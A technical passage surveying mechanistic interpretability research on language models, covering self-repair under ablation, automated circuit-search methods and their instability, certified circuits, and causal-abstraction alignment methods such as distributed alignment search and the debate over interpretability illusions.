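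One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B had a fitted contribution of $-1.78 - 1.16\lambda$ on true statements. That is −2.94 in the intact model, −1.78 at a dose of 0 and −0.62 at a dose of −1. The neuron lowers support for the right answer at all three doses, but by less as the dose falls. An ablation that removed only the core's signal would therefore raise the neuron's contribution by 1.16. This would look like repair, even though the contribution still follows the same formula.

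Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so this ratio may not be typical of the whole model.

The evidence supports a standing response more strongly than an exact straight line. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and 1 predicted the results at −0.5 and 0.5 fairly well, explaining between 65% and 91% of the variation depending on the model. But interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted them better, as did a curve. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levelled off. The fits also don't entirely rule out a switch, because they use averages over many statements. If a neuron switched on suddenly at a different dose for each statement, its average response could still be close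 to a line.

### Backup heads as counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Two of the other three hardly responded. The third, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled head 10.7.

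Head 10.7, the other negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Five of the seven counterweights were documented backup heads, but their slopes add up to only −0.31. By this measure, most of the compensation on the IOI task came from head 10.7 suppressing the correct name less, rather than from backup heads taking over.

A head that supports the right answer can also have a negative slope, for example if its contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.3 when the core loses its signal. Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads as a group already supported the correct name in the intact model, with a direct contribution of 0.57. "Released opposition" therefore describes head 10.7 well, but not the backup heads as a group, which increased their existing support.

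### How much normalisation contributes

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation might account for 30% of self-repair, while Ahmad and colleagues attributed to it at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. The two figures measure different things, so they don't conflict.

The 30% estimate comes from ablating attention heads on general text, using only the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. It compares the logit that normalisation restores with the head's original direct effect, with each ratio limited to between 0 and 100%. Rushing and Nanda describe it as a rough indication. The 4.5% figure comes from the true-or-false task and covers three later neurons, one in each of three models. Normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the change in any of these neurons' contributions.

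The earlier example, with a logit of 15 and a 2% change in scale, shows how both could be right. Normalisation adds 0.30 to the correct token's logit by magnifying everything in the residual stream, but a neuron's contribution of −0.1 changes by only −0.002. Rushing and Nanda's measure includes the whole 0.30, while Ahmad and colleagues' includes only the neuron's part. The interventions also differed. Swapping in an activation from a closely matched statement needn't shrink the stream, and in some of Ahmad and colleagues' tests the stream grew.

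Normalisation can't explain why some of the neurons went from lowering the right answer's score to raising it at large doses, because multiplying a contribution by a positive number never changes its sign. On the IOI task, Gong and colleagues kept normalisation from responding to the ablation, and the backup heads still kept about 80% of their growth in importance. Normalisation does cause some self-repair, but it doesn't explain most of the backup heads' growth.

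### What an ablation measures

An ablation measures how a model's output changes when one component's output is replaced with a particular value and the rest of the model responds. That change isn't the same as the component's contribution in the intact model. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the measured effect of the name movers was 0.28 when the backup heads could respond and 0.85 when they couldn't. Both numbers are valid, but the first is a better estimate of the effect of removing the name movers, and the second is closer to what they contribute in normal operation.

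Rushing and Nanda ask what a head's "true effect" is if it has a large direct effect but the model fully compensates for its loss. No single number can measure the head's importance, because that depends on what else is allowed to change. Self-repair makes a component's role harder to measure, but it doesn't make the role undefined. In the intact model, for example, the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, and this is true whatever other heads do after an ablation.

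The role is undefined only when the intact model doesn't favour one candidate over another, as with the two copying neurons. McGrath and colleagues suggest that formal theories of actual causation, which are meant to identify the causes of a particular event, might help assign responsibility when components compensate for each other. Anyone using such a theory would still have to choose a rule for cases like Suzy and Billy's.

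Self-repair is usually incomplete, so ablating an important component still has a visible effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that even if a model compensates for 70% of a component's large contribution, the remaining 30% may be enough to detect the component. Components with smaller effects are easier to miss, especially if the model compensates for some more than others. Better ablation methods would still leave some ambiguity on the IOI task, because other researchers have found alternative circuits that work without any backup triggered by ablation.

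## Searching one language model for several circuits

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit largely by hand, which takes too long to repeat many times. Researchers can rerun an automated search with a new random seed, different prompts or a penalty for reusing earlier answers. Several groups ran such searches in 2026 and found many different circuits for the same behaviour in one trained model. Determining whether the model uses all of these circuits is harder than finding them.

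### How an automated search works

The search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the output. Every component adds its result to the residual stream, where any later component can read it, so an edge runs from each node to every node after it. Researchers usually give each head three inputs, for its queries, keys and values. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491.

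The researcher also needs prompts that produce the behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt (with other names, for example) and a measure of success. When the researcher removes an edge from one component to another, the receiving component gets zero or the value from the corrupted prompt, while all other components still get the normal value.

Three kinds of method are common:

- ACDC, published in 2023, works backwards from the output and tests one edge at a time. It discards an edge if removing it changes the model's output distribution by less than a chosen threshold.
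- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every edge's effect at once. It multiplies the difference between the edge's normal and corrupted values by the gradient of the success measure, then keeps the highest-scoring edges. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.
- Edge Pruning and DiscoGP train a mask. They attach an adjustable number $l_e$ to each edge $e$, which sets the probability of keeping that edge. Gradient descent changes these numbers but not the model's weights, and the loss rewards correct answers and penalises extra edges.

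The researcher then runs the circuit alone to see whether it still does the task, and runs the model without it to see whether the behaviour disappears.

### Arbitrary choices and noisy scores

The circuit ACDC finds depends on the order in which it visits the heads of a layer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* varied only this order across searches for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run, only 174 appeared in every run. Reordering the heads of a layer is a symmetry of the network, so these differences can't reflect the mechanism. In an OR gate, for example, the search removes whichever copying neuron it visits first because that neuron looks unnecessary, and the other one then looks essential.

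EAP has no random step, but replacing only the names in the prompts changed its IOI circuits. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 work by Méloux and others that treated circuit search as statistical estimation. In that work, paraphrasing the prompts was enough to change EAP-IG circuits markedly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites the same work as evidence that the scores themselves vary widely between inputs.

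Some of this variation is sampling noise. Suppose two edges have average effects of 0.010 and 0.012, and each effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent, a search with 100 prompts will rank the weaker edge higher about 39% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, this falls to about 0.2%. This is practical non-identifiability, which more data can resolve.

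Different scoring methods can find different circuits for the same task, and more prompts won't resolve the disagreement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) scored the same components with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The two methods' scores had an average correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

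### Penalising overlap with earlier circuits

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also searched for alternatives deliberately. After finding one circuit with DiscoGP, the researchers ran it again with an extra term in the loss, which penalises the edges $R$ that the first circuit had used:

$$\frac{\lambda_o}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph, $\sigma(l_e)$ is the probability of keeping edge $e$, and $\lambda_o$ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss also has a completeness term, which favors circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail at the task.

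For the IOI task, this produced a circuit A with 1,158 edges and a circuit B with 1,289. With all edges outside it set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on 100% of the prompts. The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges in their union, or 4.1%, which is about twice the 46 or so that two random sets of the same sizes would share. Without the penalty, two runs from different seeds overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other benchmarks, mostly tests of grammar, the penalised pairs overlapped by 5% to 11%.

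The two IOI circuits differ mainly in how their nodes are connected. They share 64% of their nodes, but each contains around 70% of all the nodes in the graph, and two unrelated sets that large would share about 54%.

A circuit passes this accuracy test if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", whatever probabilities it gives other tokens. A stricter test leaves fewer alternatives. When *All Circuits Lead to Rome* used Edge Pruning to train IOI circuits only to choose the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When it trained them to match the model's full output distribution, the lowest overlap was 34%. The paper suggests that matching the full distribution preserves edges unrelated to the task. That may be right, but the result also means that the circuits differ partly because the accuracy test requires them to reproduce so little of what the model does.

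The researchers then repeated the penalised search until they had 20 IOI circuits. Together these used 7,382 different edges, only 11 of which appeared in all 20. The paper treats this small intersection as evidence against a common core. But if each run had chosen 3% of the edges at random, we would expect practically zero edges to appear in all 20. The 11 edges also scored over 90% on their own. So the circuits shared a part that can do most of the task, even though the search penalised reuse.

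### A circuit with three edges

Starting from those 11 edges, an exhaustive search found three that together score 86.7% without any other edges. They form a single path from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output. Removing any one of them from the intact model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, below the 50% that guessing would give.

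*All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that no single edge is indispensable, and the first result supports this. The second result is puzzling. Once head 10.7 has lost its direct connection to the output, its input from the first MLP block can affect the output only through the few components after the head, yet cutting that input as well lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%.

The three edges are harder to avoid as a group. When the researchers excluded all of them, DiscoGP found no circuit that scored above 80% on the full set of prompts. It succeeded only after they split the prompts by the order of the names. In each half, the answer is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by always choosing the name in that position, without detecting which name appears twice. The split task may therefore be much easier than the original.

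Head 10.7 is also a surprising part of a working IOI circuit because, as a negative name mover, it lowers the logit of the correct answer, "Mary", in the intact model. In the three-edge circuit, its queries and keys receive no input, so it attends equally to every token. If it lowers the logit of every name it attends to, it lowers "John" more than "Mary", because the sentence contains "John" twice and "Mary" once. That would leave "Mary" with the higher logit. This explanation is an inference from the wiring, not an experimental result.

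### The subset-sum argument

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* gives a mathematical reason to expect alternative circuits. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's preference for "Mary", a circuit's total is the sum of the amounts from the edges it keeps. There are far more subsets of edges than distinguishable sums, so many different circuits must have indistinguishable totals.

For example, if 20 edges each contribute between −1 and 1 on one prompt, there are 184,756 ways to keep 10 of them. The contributions of the 10 kept edges sum to between −10 and 10, so rounding each sum to the nearest 0.01 leaves 2,001 possible values. At least 93 circuits must therefore share a rounded value, which means their sums differ by at most 0.01.

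In general, suppose a circuit keeps $s$ of $E$ edges, each edge contributes at most $B$ in size, and the circuits have to agree on $D$ numbers to a precision of $\delta$. Two circuits must agree if

$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}.$$

If there are enough circuits for each rounded value, some two circuits that agree must also overlap little. If both also stay close enough to the full model that no answer changes, both are faithful.

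That last condition is an assumption. The counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other, so all 93 circuits in the example could disagree with the model and prefer "John". The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of prompts grows. The proof uses a coarser graph with one edge per head or MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges. With $s = 78$, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula guarantees agreement on at most 14 prompts. Circuits may agree much more often than that, but the theorem doesn't show it. The theorem also assumes that the effects of edges add up roughly linearly, which is doubtful for circuits that remove 96% of a model's edges.

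The counting step does not depend on training. A network with random weights has just as many subsets as a trained one, which raises a problem for the searches.

### Whether the search builds the circuits it finds

A mask leaves the weights alone but changes the function the network computes. Pruning can turn a network with random weights into one that performs a task. Suppose each of 32,491 edges in an untrained model pushes it towards one name or the other at random on each prompt, and the pushes add up. On ten given prompts, about 32 of the edges ($32{,}491/2^{10}$) would push towards the right name every time. A circuit of those 32 edges would get all ten prompts right, although the model was never trained.

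Testing on new prompts would rule out this particular circuit, but it might not rule out one found in a trained model. A trained model contains heads that copy names and heads that suppress them, and a mask might connect these in a way that works on new prompts but plays no role in the intact model. The three-edge circuit may be an example.

If the model ran circuits A and B side by side, B should still work after A is removed. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, but the remaining model scores the right name above the wrong one on only 46.2% of prompts. Either the 96 shared edges are vital to both circuits, or the model's other edges disrupt B when it doesn't run alone. Neither explanation fits the idea of two independent mechanisms. However, the test is biased, because the completeness term trained the mask for A to make the rest of the model fail. A more informative test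 would remove the 1,062 edges found only in A and the 1,193 found only in B, first separately and then together.

The most direct control is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If it finds equally small and accurate circuits there, finding them in the trained model is weak evidence about what training produced. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports searches of two trained models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. A second control compares a circuit's activations when it runs alone and when it runs inside the model, which should be similar if the model uses the circuit. Random circuits of the same size are a weaker control because they only show that edges chosen arbitrarily wouldn't work, and the search doesn't choose edges that way.

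### Different edges with interchangeable functions

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used several controls of this kind. In its main task, which tests copying, the model reads six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and has to produce the sixth. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

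The circuits looked slightly specialised. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable, and every model showed a gap.

Despite their different structures, the circuits functioned almost identically. Edges that ACDC selected for only one condition improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on that one. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the same four models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

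Noisy scores probably explain much of the structural difference. The researchers ranked the same edges with EAP-IG and set a cutoff at the size of the ACDC circuit. Between 59% and 84% of the edges that appeared in only one condition fell below the cutoff, while edges that appeared in every condition typically ranked well above it.

There is also stronger evidence that these circuits are part of the model's normal operation. Each one outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing it from the model reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%. The residual stream inside the circuits closely resembled the full model's. The shared edges also include the standard copying mechanism, in which some heads attend to the previous token and others use that information to find and copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention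 pattern characteristic of copying were in the part common to every condition.

However, the circuits don't work in isolation. In the main tests, the removed edges carried values from corrupted prompts. When the researchers set those edges to zero instead, the circuits in the three largest models dropped to near-chance accuracy.

The result also depends on which edges a test removes. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any one of them. This more lenient rule raised accuracy by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 when applied to the edges common to all conditions in Pythia-1.4B. Two circuits can look equally faithful because the test keeps edges that neither contains.

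### A positive control with two known mechanisms

The transfer test would be uninformative if it always classed circuits as interchangeable, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

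In six of the seven models that learned both rules, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew before they searched for circuits that the rules relied on different components in these six models.

ACDC and the transfer test detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the copying results more convincing, because it shows that the same procedure can find separate mechanisms when they exist. But this was an easy case, since the two rules used different types of component. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model might share many heads and be harder to separate.

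*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also leaves open whether the Pythia models contain redundant routes. The search might have selected different edges from several complete routes, or different dispensable edges from one route. Ablating several circuits separately and together could distinguish these possibilities.

### Disjoint subsets of 12 neurons

A search can be exhaustive if it covers only a few neurons, as in the earlier tests of 12-neuron groups in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* When the full group changed the model's preferred answer (for instance, from "Scar" to "Simba"), two subsets with no neurons in common could sometimes each make the same change. This was true in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

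Disjoint subsets don't have to be separate mechanisms. Suppose a model prefers "Scar" by 2 logits, and each of six neurons can shift the preference by 1 logit towards "Simba". Any three neurons are enough to change the answer, so the first three and the last three are disjoint subsets that can each change it. But all six neurons contribute in the same way, as in an ADDER gate, and none is a backup.

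The data fit this picture fairly well. Adding up the effects of individual neurons explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, depending on the model. If effects added exactly, two disjoint subsets could both change the answer only if the whole group's effect was more than twice the original preference. The group's median effect was 1.5 times the original preference in Qwen, which had the fewest disjoint pairs, and 1.8 to 1.9 times in the other two models. The evidence for the disjoint pairs is also less direct than for the full groups, because Yavuz identified the pairs from logits, without having the model write out its answers. He did check written answers for four small subsets, all in Qwen on the *Lion King* question, but all four shared two neurons.

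These experiments also show the limits of random controls. Setting the group that Yavuz selected on questions about capital cities to zero did far more damage than doing the same to random neurons, and the effects were similar on new questions. Yet the group's activations hardly depended on the question, so a control that swaps in values from a similar question can reveal a general disturbance that a random control misses. The two-step groups did better on another check for general disturbance. Their median effect was less than a fifth of the original preference on other questions, compared with at least 1.5 times that preference on their own question.

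### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

Li and Subramani used other tasks as a control. They studied five models and six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of its prompts. They measured consistency as the share of a single prompt's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared how much removing a task's own circuit damaged that task with how much removing other tasks' circuits damaged it.

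| Units and scoring method | Consistency (median) | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent but not specific, and circuits made of neurons were the reverse. The component circuits shared many MLP blocks across tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. For most tasks, removing the component circuit still did more damage than removing random components of the same number and type. The random control therefore showed that the components mattered to the model, but not that they had a special role in the task.

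Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks in most cases, but not for IOI, where removing the circuit left accuracy unchanged. Even where they were specific, a list of neurons that covers only 4% of what the search selects on a typical prompt is a poor description of how the model does the task in general. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani also built circuits from sparse autoencoder features. These were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

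### Certifying that a circuit is stable

Anani and colleagues developed a way to guarantee that small changes to the set of examples won't change a circuit. Their method repeatedly deletes each example with probability $p$, runs any chosen search on the remaining examples, and records how often each component appears. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if the component appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, certifies it as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than that fraction, and otherwise leaves it undecided.

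The guarantee follows from the random deletions. If someone changes $r$ examples, a run deletes all of them with probability $p^r$, and the change then can't affect its result. A component's frequency can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. If it started above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $p^r \geq 1.5 - \tau$, so the number of changes that the method can tolerate is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

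With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, this gives $r = 5$. Each run then uses about a tenth of the examples, so the guarantee is useful only if the search works on small samples. The frequencies are also estimated from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

Leaving out the undecided components also made the circuits smaller. On IOI and two other language tasks in GPT-2 small, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits and were at least as accurate. In image classifiers, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unusual images, such as crocodiles in unfamiliar settings. This suggests that some of the discarded components reflected accidental features of the examples.

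The certificate covers only changes to the examples used by one search method. It doesn't cover a change of scoring method, which altered Li and Subramani's circuits more than a change of task did. It also can't rule out an equally good alternative that the search never selects, such as a head that ACDC always tests and discards first.

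## Matching a chosen algorithm to a network's activations

Researchers can start with a proposed algorithm and look for its intermediate values in the network's activations, instead of searching for a circuit. Méloux and colleagues did this for XOR, counting perfect mappings by searching over groups of neurons. In a language model, each value may be spread across thousands of neurons, so researchers usually train a map to find it. The result depends heavily on which maps they allow.

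### Swapping one variable

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complex system. Changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the matching part of the system. To test this on a network, researchers choose a base input and a source input. They run the algorithm on the base input but give one variable the value it has on the source input, then make the matching swap in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

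Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$". Its two neurons are

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. The proposed algorithm stores the two inputs as separate variables and then combines them.

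Suppose $h_1$ holds the first variable. Take $(0,1)$ as the base and $(1,1)$ as the source. The algorithm predicts that swapping in the source's first variable will change the answer to "true". In the network, $h_1$ changes from −0.34 to 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the answer is still "false" and the prediction fails.

The first input is actually stored along the direction $v = (0.94, 0.34)$, which mixes both neurons. To swap only the part of the activation along a direction $v$ of length 1, one computes

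$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

Here $v\cdot h$ is 0 for the base and 1 for the source, so the new activation is $(-0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28)$. The sum is now 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as predicted.

This direction passes all 16 combinations of base and source. But the wrong choice, $h_1$, passes 15 of them, an accuracy of 94%. A network that always answered "false" would score 75%, because the algorithm predicts "false" in 12 of the 16 cases. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence without a baseline for comparison.

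### Learning the directions

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions automatically. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust a rotation of its activations until swapping the chosen coordinates has the effect that the algorithm predicts. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, although a later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number of coordinates.

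One test of distributed alignment search (DAS) used a network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm first checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached 100% accuracy, while a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. In the third layer, DAS was at chance, 50%.

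Even a perfect score can leave it unclear what a variable represents. Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a set of directions that scored 100% accuracy and seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". When the researchers searched within those directions, they found that the model stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

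### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

A successful swap also doesn't prove that the network normally uses the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that one can build a misleading direction from two parts:

- A disconnected part varies with the input but can't affect the output.
- A dormant part can affect the output but normally doesn't vary with the input.

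Swapping activations along the disconnected part alone has no effect on the output, and swapping along the dormant part alone changes nothing because its value is the same for both inputs. Swapping along the sum of the two takes the difference in the disconnected part and adds it to both parts, so the dormant part changes and affects the output.

Their example is a network with three hidden units that outputs its input:

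$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Swapping along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, changes the activation from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output is then $4 + 1 = 5$, which is what a swap of the input should produce. Yet the third unit hasn't changed, and the second unit has a value it never takes in normal operation.

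Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Earlier heads in the circuit send the name movers a signal for whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence. The researchers used DAS to search for this signal in two places between those heads: the MLP block in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the other name on average.

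| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. Replacing the block's whole activation made the model slightly more confident. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects, and the direction closely matched the one the name movers' attention was most sensitive to. DAS can therefore find both real and misleading signals.

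Misleading directions may be common in MLP blocks. The block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect the block's output. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They expect such directions in any unused MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

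### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the test may reject good explanations. They also argue that the illusions seen in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both this reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticises.

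The three-unit network shows why the definition is hard to settle. The hidden activation along $v$ has size $x/\sqrt2$ and is multiplied by an output weight of $\sqrt2$, so this direction contributes $x$. The third unit also contributes $x$, and the direction $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ contributes $-x$. We could say that the third unit carries the signal, or that $v$ carries it while the other two contributions cancel. Because the hidden units are linear, rotating their basis leaves the network's function unchanged, so we can't use the function to choose between the accounts. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example.

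They give two reasons to prefer the first kind of account in GPT-2. Heads and MLP blocks seem to do different jobs, so an explanation shouldn't mix their activations freely. It would also be surprising if every MLP block between two communicating components contained strong signals that happened to cancel. They admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, so these are arguments about plausibility. It is therefore still disputed whether a direction must work without its disconnected part to count as the network's own variable. The experiments show that a swap can succeed at a place where replacing the whole activation has almost no effect, so a successful swap isn't enough to locate a mechanism.

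### Matching any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, one can match a network perfectly to any algorithm for the task it solves. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all texts can.
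- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for language models. They prove that transformers almost certainly meet the second condition before training, if one ignores rounding.

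The proof turns the map into a lookup table. Consider one layer of an XOR network, and number the four inputs 1 to 4. The map can translate the activation for input $i$ into the coordinates $(i,i)$, so that either coordinate identifies the input. The first coordinate represents the algorithm's variable and the second is spare. Replacing the first coordinate for input $i$ with the one for input $j$ gives $(j,i)$. Of the 16 possible pairs, only the four with $i=j$ correspond to normal activations. The map has to translate the other 12 back into activations before the rest of the network can run, and it can send each pair to any unused activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts.

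For example, the earlier "not both" and "one side only" algorithms predict different outputs for a swap from $(0,0)$ into $(1,1)$. One map can translate the swapped pair into an activation that produces output 1, matching the first algorithm, and another map can translate it into an activation that produces output 0, matching the second. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference between the algorithms comes entirely from the maps.

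Even with infinitely many inputs, the map needs only countably many activations, and each output has uncountably many available. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from data.

### Alignment with untrained models

They compared single neurons, rotations and a nonlinear, invertible neural network to see which maps can be learned in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations failed in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments, but the nonlinear map was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher using rotations would conclude that the variables are easiest to find in the first layer, while one using the nonlinear map would see no difference between layers.

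The nonlinear map also reached more than 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the task itself. On the IOI task, it reached 100% on untrained Pythia models of every tested size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model still preserves information about its input, and its later layers still turn different activations into different outputs, so the map can supply the rest of the computation.

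Even the nonlinear map failed to match some algorithms to the network's activations. One proposed algorithm for the task with pairs stores the first object and does everything else in a single step. The map's accuracy for this algorithm stayed near 50%. With 1,000 training examples, the map fitted more than 99% of them, but with 1.28 million it never fitted more than 55%. A perfect map exists if the theorem's conditions hold, but the trained map probably lacked the capacity to represent it.

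### Limits on the map

One response is to allow only simple maps. In Pythia-410M, rotations became more accurate during training, roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the largest nonlinear map was almost perfect throughout. This makes the linear results look more informative. Sutter and colleagues say they share this intuition but can't justify it formally. The theory doesn't justify it either, because an invertible translation of a network's states preserves any abstraction that already holds, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains.

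A limit is also a hypothesis about how networks store information. The strictest one assigns each variable its own set of neurons. *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that researchers typically consider this too strong. There is more support for the hypothesis that networks store variables as linear directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. But researchers mostly search with linear methods, so they could easily have missed such cases.

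Linear maps can still find structure in random networks. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on untrained networks. Accuracy stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small but rose when it was far larger than the 16-dimensional input, because DAS had more random structure to search. *Perturbation* (2026) concludes that linear DAS is too expressive, since it finds causal directions in untrained models, but also not expressive enough, since it can't find nonlinear structure.

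### New inputs and natural activations

Testing the map on new inputs helps detect a lookup table only if they differ enough from the training inputs. In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained Pythia-410M but still scored perfectly on the trained one. Rotations also scored reasonably well on the trained model. These results are the best evidence that alignment can detect something training produced.

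The same test wouldn't have caught the dormant pathway in GPT-2, because a pathway that is always available can generalize as well as one the model uses. Makelov and colleagues had already evaluated their directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, and the misleading direction still worked.

One could also require swaps to produce activations like those the network normally has. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with interventions that fail to do this. The requirement would rule out the swap in the three-unit network, where the second unit is normally zero. In GPT-2, the misleading swap also pushed the MLP block's output outside its usual range.

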